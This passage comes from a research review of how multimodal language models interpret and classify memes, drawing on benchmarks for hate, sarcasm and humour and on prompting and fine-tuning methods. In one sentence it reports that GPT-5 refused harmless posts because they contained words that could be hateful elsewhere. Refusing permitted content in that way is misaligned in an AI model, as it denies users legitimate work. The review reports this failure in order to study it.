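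Chowdhury and colleagues did not count the errors of each type, so we can't tell from their cases which cause is more common. They also found that a model can label a meme correctly despite the same lack of understanding. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but it objected to a harmless stock phrase about white people and ignored the racist line. LLaVA correctly labelled a misogynistic meme as hateful, but because of a phrase that does not appear in the meme.

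### Missing cultural knowledge

If a model fails because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should correct the answer. Two studies from 2026 tested this, but both measured how well models explain memes, so neither shows directly that the same facts would improve a model's labels.

Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi for *MemeCULT-1K*. Annotators wrote three explanations of each meme and a short note on its cultural background. Thirteen models from 2025 then explained each meme in one sentence, first from the image alone and then with the note. The team compared the answers with the human explanations using SBERT, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Human explanations of the same meme averaged 78 when compared with one another, where 100 is a perfect match.

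With the notes, the models' average similarity to the human explanations rose from 44.6 to 56.4. Three people also graded nine of the models on 100 memes per language, and the average grade rose from about 2.7 to 3.5 out of 5. These are the results for five models, averaged over the three languages:

| Model | Similarity without note | Similarity with note | Human grade without note | Human grade with note |
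|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 | 56.6 | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51.0 | 56.4 | 3.42 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 54.5 | 2.73 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.0 | 64.0 | 2.12 | 2.93 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 39.6 | 63.6 | 1.82 | 2.98 |

The two smallest models have the highest similarity with the note but the lowest human grades. They may have scored well on similarity by repeating the note, which can nearly state the answer. In the paper's sample entry, the note says that the meme is about two named cricketers making similar mistakes, and the human explanations say the same with slightly more detail. The human grades are therefore better evidence, though a copied answer could also impress a grader.

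With the notes, similarity rose by about 20 points on the Bengali memes and 8 on the English ones, even though the team labelled more of the English memes as requiring cultural knowledge (41%, against 31% of the Bengali memes). The notes may therefore have supplied more than cultural knowledge. The sample notes are in English, so they may have worked partly as a translation for models that read Bengali poorly.

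Dipto and colleagues also sorted the errors of two models by type and checked how many the note corrected. The ranges cover the three languages:

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Pro: share of errors | Corrected by the note | Gemma 3 12B: share of errors | Corrected by the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cultural knowledge | 16–26% | 13–33% | 34–63% | 9–22% |
| Wrong person, place or reference | 23–41% | 12–52% | 7–12% | 7–27% |
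| Misread wordplay, dialect or script | 13–20% | 0–39% | 9–21% | 5–15% |
| Literal description | 7–10% | 0–50% | 12–24% | 22–25% |

The notes corrected at most a third of the errors that the annotators had blamed on missing cultural knowledge. Either the notes often left out the fact that mattered, or the models could not use it, or the annotators were wrong about the cause. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases, but the success rate was low for both models and in all three languages.

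In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried to find where an explanation fails. They collected 1,253 Chinese and English memes, about half of them on anime, comics and games. In one, an ancient Chinese official holds an Oscar statuette. A model described the picture correctly but took it for a joke about political scheming. It had not recognised the official as the strategist Zhuge Liang mourning his rival Zhou Yu, so it missed the joke that his grief is a performance.

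The team scored four parts of each explanation separately: what is visible, who or what it refers to, the necessary background, and how these produce the joke. Each part has a checklist, and an explanation passes that part only if two judge models agree that it covers every item. These are the pass rates for five of the 26 models:

| Model | Visible content | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning | All four |
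|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be partly an artefact, because the team also used it to write the checklists and to serve as one of the two judges. But the other judge, GPT-5.1, ranked the 26 models almost identically.

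Every model's explanations covered visible content better than background knowledge, by 15 to 29 points. The models may still have had this knowledge but left it out, perhaps because they didn't identify why it was relevant.

To test whether more facts would help, the team had each model guess the names of the people and works in a meme, matched the guesses against a curated list of cultural references, and searched the web for the matches. Adding the search results to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on all four parts from 40.9% to 47.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60.3% to 63.9%. An ordinary web search without the list raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only to 44.1%, so identifying the right reference first helped.

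These gains show that missing knowledge causes some of the failures. But the search fixed only 21% of GPT-5.6 Sol's incomplete explanations and made 14% of its complete ones worse. Some of the remaining failures may have had other causes, and the search may have missed the right facts.

Among these studies of culture, only the one by Wang, Ren and colleagues measures classification. A prompt in the memes' own language adds no facts, though it might help a model use what it knows. In their zero-shot tests over six languages, such prompts raised average macro-F1 slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.663 to 0.671) and more for InstructBLIP. They lowered it for the other four models in the comparison, including GPT-4o mini (0.621 to 0.553). Wang, Ren and colleagues nevertheless recommend native-language prompts in their abstract as an effective remedy.

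### Irony taken literally

Another hateful meme in Chowdhury and colleagues' test puts the words "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a border agent with a distressed immigrant family. Claude 3 Haiku took the caption literally, described a family's trip to Mexico, and answered "non-hateful".

Qwen2 gave the same label for a different reason. Its answer described the border agent and the probable immigrants and called the caption humorous or ironic, but identified nothing offensive in it. The team presents both answers as literal readings. Qwen2's error seems closer to mistaking hate for a joke, because its answer recognised the irony but missed its cruelty.

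In Dipto and colleagues' error counts, literal description is less common in the stronger model. Pure failures of reasoning also seem rare. In *MemeBench*, only about 2% of a typical model's answers named the right figures and gave the right background but still missed the joke. Literal readings therefore seem to accompany a missing name or fact more often than an inability to connect known facts. Both studies measure explanations, so their figures are weak evidence of how often literal reading causes a wrong label.

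Sarcasm detection should show literal reading most directly, but most sarcasm tests record only a yes or a no. A model that answers "not sarcastic" may have read the tweet literally or may just prefer that label.

### Reliance on the caption

Claude 3 Haiku's answer about the Mexican family trip could have come from the caption alone. Wang, Ren and colleagues give broader evidence that captions strongly influence labels. They translated each caption into the other languages with Google Translate, supplied the translation in the prompt, and left the picture unchanged. They report that every model did best with the original caption.

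Some of the drop comes from poor translation. Native speakers rated how well the translations preserved meaning, and the average ratings ranged from 2.9 out of 4 for Spanish into English to 4 for German into English. The original words also remained visible in the picture, so the models received the caption in two languages. Using both versions might have caused errors, so the drop doesn't prove that the models didn't use the pictures.

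The benign confounders that share a caption with a hateful meme would allow a cleaner test. Chowdhury and colleagues included confounders in their 500 memes but did not report separate scores for them.

Misreading the picture is seldom the main problem when newer models explain memes. In Dipto and colleagues' analysis, explanations that contradicted or ignored clear visual evidence made up only 1% to 2% of the errors. But adding text to the prompt can lead models to leave out visual detail. When the *MemeBench* team added search results, the share of explanations that covered all the visible content fell for each of the four models they studied closely, including by 9 points for Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) and 0.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

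### What newer models still get wrong

*IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 and Kimi K3, both from 2026 and among the newest models in this group of studies. The models had to identify which social groups each of 1,110 political memes depicts, whether the meme's maker sides with or against each group, and what role each group plays, such as hero, villain or fool. The memes have no hate or humour labels. One meme shows a climate-change denier as the wise character and a climate activist as the fool, and sides with the denier.

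These are the zero-shot macro-F1 scores for four of the nine models, on a scale of 0 to 100. The random program guesses each label as often as it occurs:

| Model | Social groups | Side taken | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 | 52.0 | 93.2 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.8 | 92.6 | 57.9 |
| GLM-4.1V (2025) | 38.6 | 79.6 | 46.6 |
| Pixtral 12B (2024) | 35.6 | 78.0 | 40.6 |
| Random guessing | 11.5 | 64.9 | 21.1 |

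Gemini 3.6 can usually tell whom a meme targets, an essential step in recognising implicit hate. The score of 93.2 makes this look easier than it would be in practice, because the prompt listed the groups present. When Gemini 3.6 had to answer all three questions using its own list of groups, on a sample of 214 memes, it averaged 58.7, compared with 49.4 for five people without training in the task.

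Identifying the groups was the hardest of the three tasks, with 38 possible labels. Gemini 3.6 found most of the groups in the gold labels (recall 74) but also named many others (precision 46). Some of the extra groups may be correct, since a group counted only if at least two of the three annotators named it.

Bollici and colleagues report that when Gemini 3.6 chose the wrong role, it usually still classified the portrayal correctly as positive or negative. But it often used "villain" where another negative role was correct, or gave one character's role to that character's opponent.

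More background information did not help here. Many memes reuse a template, a familiar picture with a conventional meaning, so the team added descriptions of the templates from the website Know Your Meme. Gemini 3.6's score on roles fell from 65.2 to 61.9. The team suggests this is because the descriptions focus on where templates come from, while people often use them in unconventional ways.

Stronger models are clearly better at describing what a meme shows. They also identify more of the people and references in it, although even Gemini 3.1 Pro missed some of the required background in 30% of its *MemeBench* explanations. The evidence for both improvements comes from tests in which models explain memes.

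There is no comparable sign of steady progress in detecting hate disguised as a joke. In Sharshar and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) found less of the covert harm than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sensitive words also still triggered false alarms in 2025. In Sun and colleagues' test of hate detection, most of the harmless posts that GPT-5 refused contained words that would have been hateful in another context.

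## What reasoning, examples and training change

A zero-shot model may mislabel a meme because it answers without first working out the meaning, lacks the dataset's labelling rule, or cannot tell the classes apart. Each cause has a different remedy, so whether a remedy works is evidence about the cause. Step-by-step reasoning can address the first cause, but it adds no information about how annotators label memes. Labelled examples show how annotators separate the classes. Fine-tuning can also provide this information, and it can train the model to detect features it previously missed.

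### Reasoning before the label

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a label, and that reasoning becomes part of the input for the choice. With the skunk meme, a model that has just written that skunks stink is more likely to recognise the insult. But reasoning can't settle whether the meme is "little sarcastic" or "very sarcastic", because that depends on the annotators' habits. It can also lead to the wrong label, since a model that has just written a paragraph about irony may then choose "very sarcastic".

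Sakib and colleagues asked their eight models to interpret the picture, the text and the metaphor of each Bangla meme before labelling it. The human grades for the explanations are on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model (2025) | Sarcasm accuracy, direct | Sarcasm accuracy, reasoning first | Explanation grade, direct | Explanation grade, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 42.9% | 81 | 85 |
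| Gemma 3 12B | 42.8% | 45.2% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.7% | 45.3% | 69 | 79 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38.9% | 40.0% | 26 | 34 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 38.1% | 46.4% | 13 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.3% | 44.6% | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.2% | 45.0% | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.9% | 46.9% | 36 | 39 |

Sarcasm accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, but always answering "little sarcastic" would still have beaten all of them. Llama gained 19 points and only came close to that baseline. Claude fell 26 points, but this may be a reporting error, since its accuracy and F1 are inconsistent. On humour, four models improved and four got worse. On sentiment, seven got worse.

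With reasoning, every model's explanations improved, in both the human grades and the automatic check of their core meaning. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the models understand the memes but not choose the dataset's labels. However, seven of the eight models scored lower when the automatic check covered only the metaphor in the caption.

The LLM Council, in which several models discuss each meme, shows the same split more sharply. It explained the core meaning correctly for 69% of the memes, compared with 53% for Claude alone. But its accuracy on humour was 53.2%, 28 points lower than it would have scored by always answering "funny". Sakib and colleagues think the discussion favours broad, appealing interpretations over the strict boundaries between labels.

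Reasoning has mixed effects on hate detection too. When Kmainasi and colleagues asked three commercial models to give reasons, the yes-or-no scores barely changed. The larger models got better at naming the type of hate, but Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse at it when it reasoned in Arabic. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which always reasons first, did much worse than the Instruct version on the yes-or-no question but had a slightly higher macro-F1 on the finer labels (0.191 against 0.176). But *MIND* reports that a step-by-step prompt worked better than a direct question, and uses one for all its baselines.

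### More reasoning, still without labels

*MIND* introduces a method of the same name, which spends more computation on each meme and gives the model other memes for context, without their labels:

1. A program finds the three most similar memes in an unlabelled collection, using CLIP to compare pictures and captions.
2. The model analyses the three in order, adding to its notes each time.
3. It repeats the analysis in reverse order, so that no meme always comes last.
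4. Two copies of the model, called debaters, each receive one set of notes and label the target meme.
5. If they disagree, a third copy reads both arguments and decides.

PrismAgent, from Ding, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *PrismAgent*, adds an exercise in imagining what the maker of the meme intended:

1. The model rewrites the caption twice, once as a well-meaning person might have written it and once as a malicious person might have.
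2. For the original and both rewrites, it finds similar unlabelled memes and interprets them one after another.
3. It judges the original meme three times, each time with a different set of interpretations.
4. If the three judgements differ, the model summarises what the similar memes have in common and uses the summary to reach a final decision.

These are the accuracies for three base models, alone and with each method:

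| Base model | Method | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | None | 62.3% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| | MIND | 68.9% | 60.8% | 68.9% |
| | PrismAgent | 70.6% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B (2024) | None | 67.5% | 64.0% | 71.3% |
| | MIND | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| | PrismAgent | 71.2% | 66.8% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | None | 64.7% | 60.4% | 80.0% |
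| | MIND | 64.8% | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| | PrismAgent | 67.5% | 68.2% | 80.5% |

Accuracy is the safer measure here because the macro-F1 reported for LLaVA-1.6-34B with MIND is higher than its accuracy on two of the datasets. That is impossible on a yes-or-no task if the model always answers.

Part of the improvement with MIND comes from correcting a preference for one label. On MAMI, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy of 60.1% and macro-F1 of 55.5 imply that it got about 92% of one class right and 28% of the other. With MIND, it got about 73% and 65% right. A model that separated the classes as well as the original (the same $d'$) but had no preference would have been about 66% accurate, so removing the preference could explain six of the nine points gained. On Hateful Memes, the same correction would explain only about one of the 5.6 points gained, so the extra steps probably did help the model tell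 the classes apart.

On Hateful Memes, *MIND* gained less from the similar memes than from the repeated analysis. Replacing the similar memes with random ones lowered accuracy only from 60.8% to 60.4%, although it lowered accuracy on HarMeme by four points. Keeping the similar memes but skipping the notes lowered accuracy on Hateful Memes to 57.2%. The effect of Ding and colleagues' rewrites is less certain. Their two tests without rewrites scored 60.0% and 63.4% on Hateful Memes, compared with 64.0% for the full method.

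These gains require many more model calls. MIND needs about eight times the computation of an ordinary zero-shot answer because it uses six analyses and two debaters, and sometimes a judge. By the same count, PrismAgent needs about 14 model calls, or 16 when the judgements differ. On MAMI, this extra computation improved Gemini 2.0 Flash by half a point at most. A vote over eight ordinary answers would be a useful comparison, since it needs about as much computation as MIND.

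A better prompt might raise accuracy as much as the methods in the table. GPT-4o (2024) was 65.0% accurate on Hateful Memes in Mei and colleagues' test, 68.8% in *MIND* and 75.5% in Van and Wu's test, where the prompt included a detailed definition of hate. The tests also differ in other ways, but the 10.5-point gap between the lowest and highest results is larger than most of the gains listed there.

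### Where annotators draw the line

Kmainasi and colleagues tested what labels add by giving Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) no examples, then five labelled examples, and finally fine-tuning on 3,500 labelled memes.

A program selected examples separately for each test meme. It ranked the labelled memes once by how similar their captions were to the test meme's and once by how similar their pictures were, then combined the rankings, favouring memes near the top of both. Examples selected this way worked better than random ones. A single example lowered the score below the zero-shot result, while three or five raised it.

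For fine-tuning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At the team's chosen rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072.

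The false-alarm rates and $d'$ below follow from the reported scores:

| Set-up | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.643 | 31.8% | 4.1% | 1.3 |
| Five retrieved examples | 0.708 | 45.4% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.768 | 65.6% | 13.1% | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning doubled the share of hateful memes found, but $d'$ rose only slightly. If the zero-shot model had flagged 13.1% of the harmless memes, it would have found about 56% of the hateful ones. A lower threshold alone could therefore explain about 24 of the 34 points gained in recall. The zero-shot model could already separate many hateful memes from harmless ones, but it had not learned how mild an attack the annotators would still call hateful. Kmainasi and colleagues similarly attribute the low recall mainly to the zero-shot setting. The remaining gain suggests that training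 also somewhat improved the model's ability to separate the two.

A much smaller system can learn this boundary about as well. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (Khelili and Abdeli, 2026) describes an October 2026 entry in a competition on hateful Arabic memes. The system combined an Arabic text model with CLIP, and only 40 million of its 467 million parameters were trained. On 500 test memes, it was 79.4% accurate with a macro-F1 of 0.760. It flagged 104 of the 148 hateful memes and 59 of the 352 harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.5, the same as the fine-tuned Qwen's.

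The competition probably reused the AHA-Memes dataset, although Khelili and Abdeli describe its data as different. The two training sets have the same size and identical counts for sarcasm, humour and exclusion, and the competition's two test portions together contain the same number of hateful memes as the AHA-Memes test set. If the data are the same, the comparison with Qwen is fairly direct.

The annotators used "humour" and "sarcasm" only for memes that are not hateful, a rule that nobody could infer from the memes alone. Khelili and Abdeli therefore lowered the scores for these two labels whenever the system classified a meme as hateful. Together with separate thresholds for each label, this raised macro-F1 on the finer labels from 0.297 to 0.309.

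Labelled examples do not always help much. When Mei and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) four examples, its accuracy on Hateful Memes rose only from 63.2% to 63.8%. In *MIND*, three similar labelled memes raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 55.2% to 60.6%, but the method without labels reached 60.8%.

### Warnings about likely mistakes

Labels can also be used to warn a model about likely mistakes. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents PatMD, which stores descriptions of how a model might misjudge a meme. For each labelled meme, a model first fills in four levels of detail: the broad category, the target, the rhetorical technique and how the meme applies it. It then looks at the gold label and explains why someone might wrongly flag the meme if it is harmless, or how the harm could escape notice if it is harmful.

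For a new meme, PatMD retrieves both harmful and harmless candidates that resemble it. It ranks them by

$$S = \alpha S_{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha) S_{\text{text}} + S_{\text{tree}}$$

where the first two terms measure similarity of picture and caption, $\alpha$ sets their relative weight, and $S_{\text{tree}}$ adds a bonus for each of the four levels that matches, stopping at the first mismatch. In one example, two memes use "vegetable" as an insult to disabled people but look quite different. Their content similarity is only 0.55, but matches on all four levels raise the score to 0.95. PatMD then adds the warnings from the best matches to the prompt.

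On 6,626 memes across five tasks, Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 8.30% in F1 and 7.71% in accuracy over the methods they compared. These averages do not measure how much the warnings alone improve a single base model. Each new meme requires a search and at least one extra model call to fill in the four levels, but the stored warnings need to be written only once.

Although the team calls these warnings patterns of misjudgement, the model generates them by predicting what could go wrong, not by recording errors that it made. The warnings also depend on gold labels. PatMD needs no fine-tuning, but it is not zero-shot in the sense that MIND and PrismAgent are.

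### Better labels, weaker metaphors

Learning the labels does not guarantee a better understanding of the memes. Sakib and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on 2,550 Bangla memes, using both the labels and the human explanations:

| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 12B, zero-shot | Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over five tasks | 54.6% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 73.4% |
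| Sarcasm accuracy | 30.2% | 55.5% | 42.8% | 58.8% |
| Human grade, whole explanation | 15 | 32 | 14 | 19 |
| Human grade, metaphor in the caption | 37 | 28 | 25 | 19 |
| Human grade, metaphor in the picture | 19 | 14 | 16 | 8 |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves the labels but worsens interpretation, perhaps by encouraging shortcuts. Grades for metaphors support this, but grades for whole explanations rose. Training may have taught the models to write explanations in the annotators' style without making them better at working out how the picture and caption create the meaning.

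Most of the gain in accuracy required little understanding of the memes. Always choosing the most common label would average 70.6% over the five tasks, and the fine-tuned models score only two to three points higher. The exception is sarcasm, where the two models beat the baseline of 49.6% by 6 and 9 points, although the margin of error on 450 test memes is almost 5 points.

### Telling look-alikes apart

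On Hateful Memes, training changed much more than the decision threshold. Mei and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own two-stage method, LMM-RGCL. The first stage teaches the model to write the correct label and trains a small classifier on the model's internal representation of the meme. The second freezes the main model and adjusts the small added networks so that memes end up close to others with the same label and far from those with different labels.

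For each training meme, the program looks up a similar meme with the same label and a similar one with the opposite label. The second stage then reduces

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

together with the ordinary classification error. Here $s^+$ is the similarity to the meme with the same label and $s^-$ the similarity to the one with the opposite label. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.64. If training changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.37. Hateful Memes suits this method well, because its benign confounders are near-copies of hateful memes with the opposite label.

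| Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| Four examples | 71.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3% | 78.6% |
| LMM-RGCL | 91.1% | 82.1% |

The rise in AUROC from 71.9% to 91.1% means training improved the model's ranking of the memes, not just its threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption behind $d'$, the best possible threshold would have raised the zero-shot accuracy only to about 66%. The trained model's accuracy of 82.1% is close to the 84.7% that human annotators reached. Training took less than four hours on one graphics processor.

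But the new ability was largely specific to the dataset used for training. After ordinary fine-tuning on Hateful Memes, the model's accuracy on HarMeme fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. On MAMI, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 61.9%, but AUROC fell from 76.2% to 71.1%.

Mei and colleagues adapted the LMM-RGCL model to a new dataset without retraining it. For each meme, their method finds the most similar labelled memes in the new dataset and takes a vote among their labels, giving closer memes more weight. This raised accuracy to 81.7% on HarMeme and 75.6% on MAMI. Results kept improving as the vote included more memes, up to about 20, while adding more examples to a prompt brought no consistent gain. The new dataset's labels were therefore useful, but the model used them poorly when they were in the prompt.

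### Training a model to judge cartoons

If reasoning prompts don't reliably help, perhaps models need training in how to reason about a joke. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tried this on the New Yorker caption contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and vote on them. They trained open Qwen2.5-VL models (2025) in three stages:

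1. The model read discussions among caption writers, editors' analyses and guides to writing captions.
2. It learned from worked examples that identify what is odd in a cartoon and how each caption explains it. In one, a giant amoeba occupies an aeroplane seat, and the winning caption complains that he should have bought two seats even if he is single-celled.
3. It practised on its own, and training reinforced the answers with the highest rewards. Correct choices and proper formatting earned rewards. Attention to the picture and good style earned more, but only if the choice was correct.

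The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was in the news in December 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас*, told Russian readers that AI had learned to understand humour better than people who are not professional cartoonists. The headline mentions memes, but the training and the main tests used cartoons. The results are more mixed than the headline suggests:

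| | Match a caption to its cartoon | Pick the crowd's favourite | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30th–39th or 300th–309th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before training | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B after training | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| One expert | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
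| Chance | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model beat both o3 and the non-experts in the second column, but o3 did better in the first and third. The comparison includes none of the strongest closed models of 2026.

Prompting improved accuracy less than training did. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the crowd's favourites rose from 49.9% to 54.0% with worked examples in the prompt, to 57.7% with a step-by-step prompt, and to 68.1% with training. For the smallest version, the worked examples alone added only two points, while the full training added nine. The percentages are consistent with a test of 385 pairs, which would have a margin of error of four to five points, so the contribution of each stage is uncertain.

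These tests measure how well a model predicts other people's taste. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), which turned the contest into a benchmark, points out that humour is subjective and that work on the contest models the raters' average preferences. The trained model, the untrained one and the non-experts were all close to chance in the last column, where both captions did fairly well in the vote. The expert agreed with the crowd on only 40% of these pairs, so picking the crowd's favourite of two decent captions may have little to do with understanding the joke.
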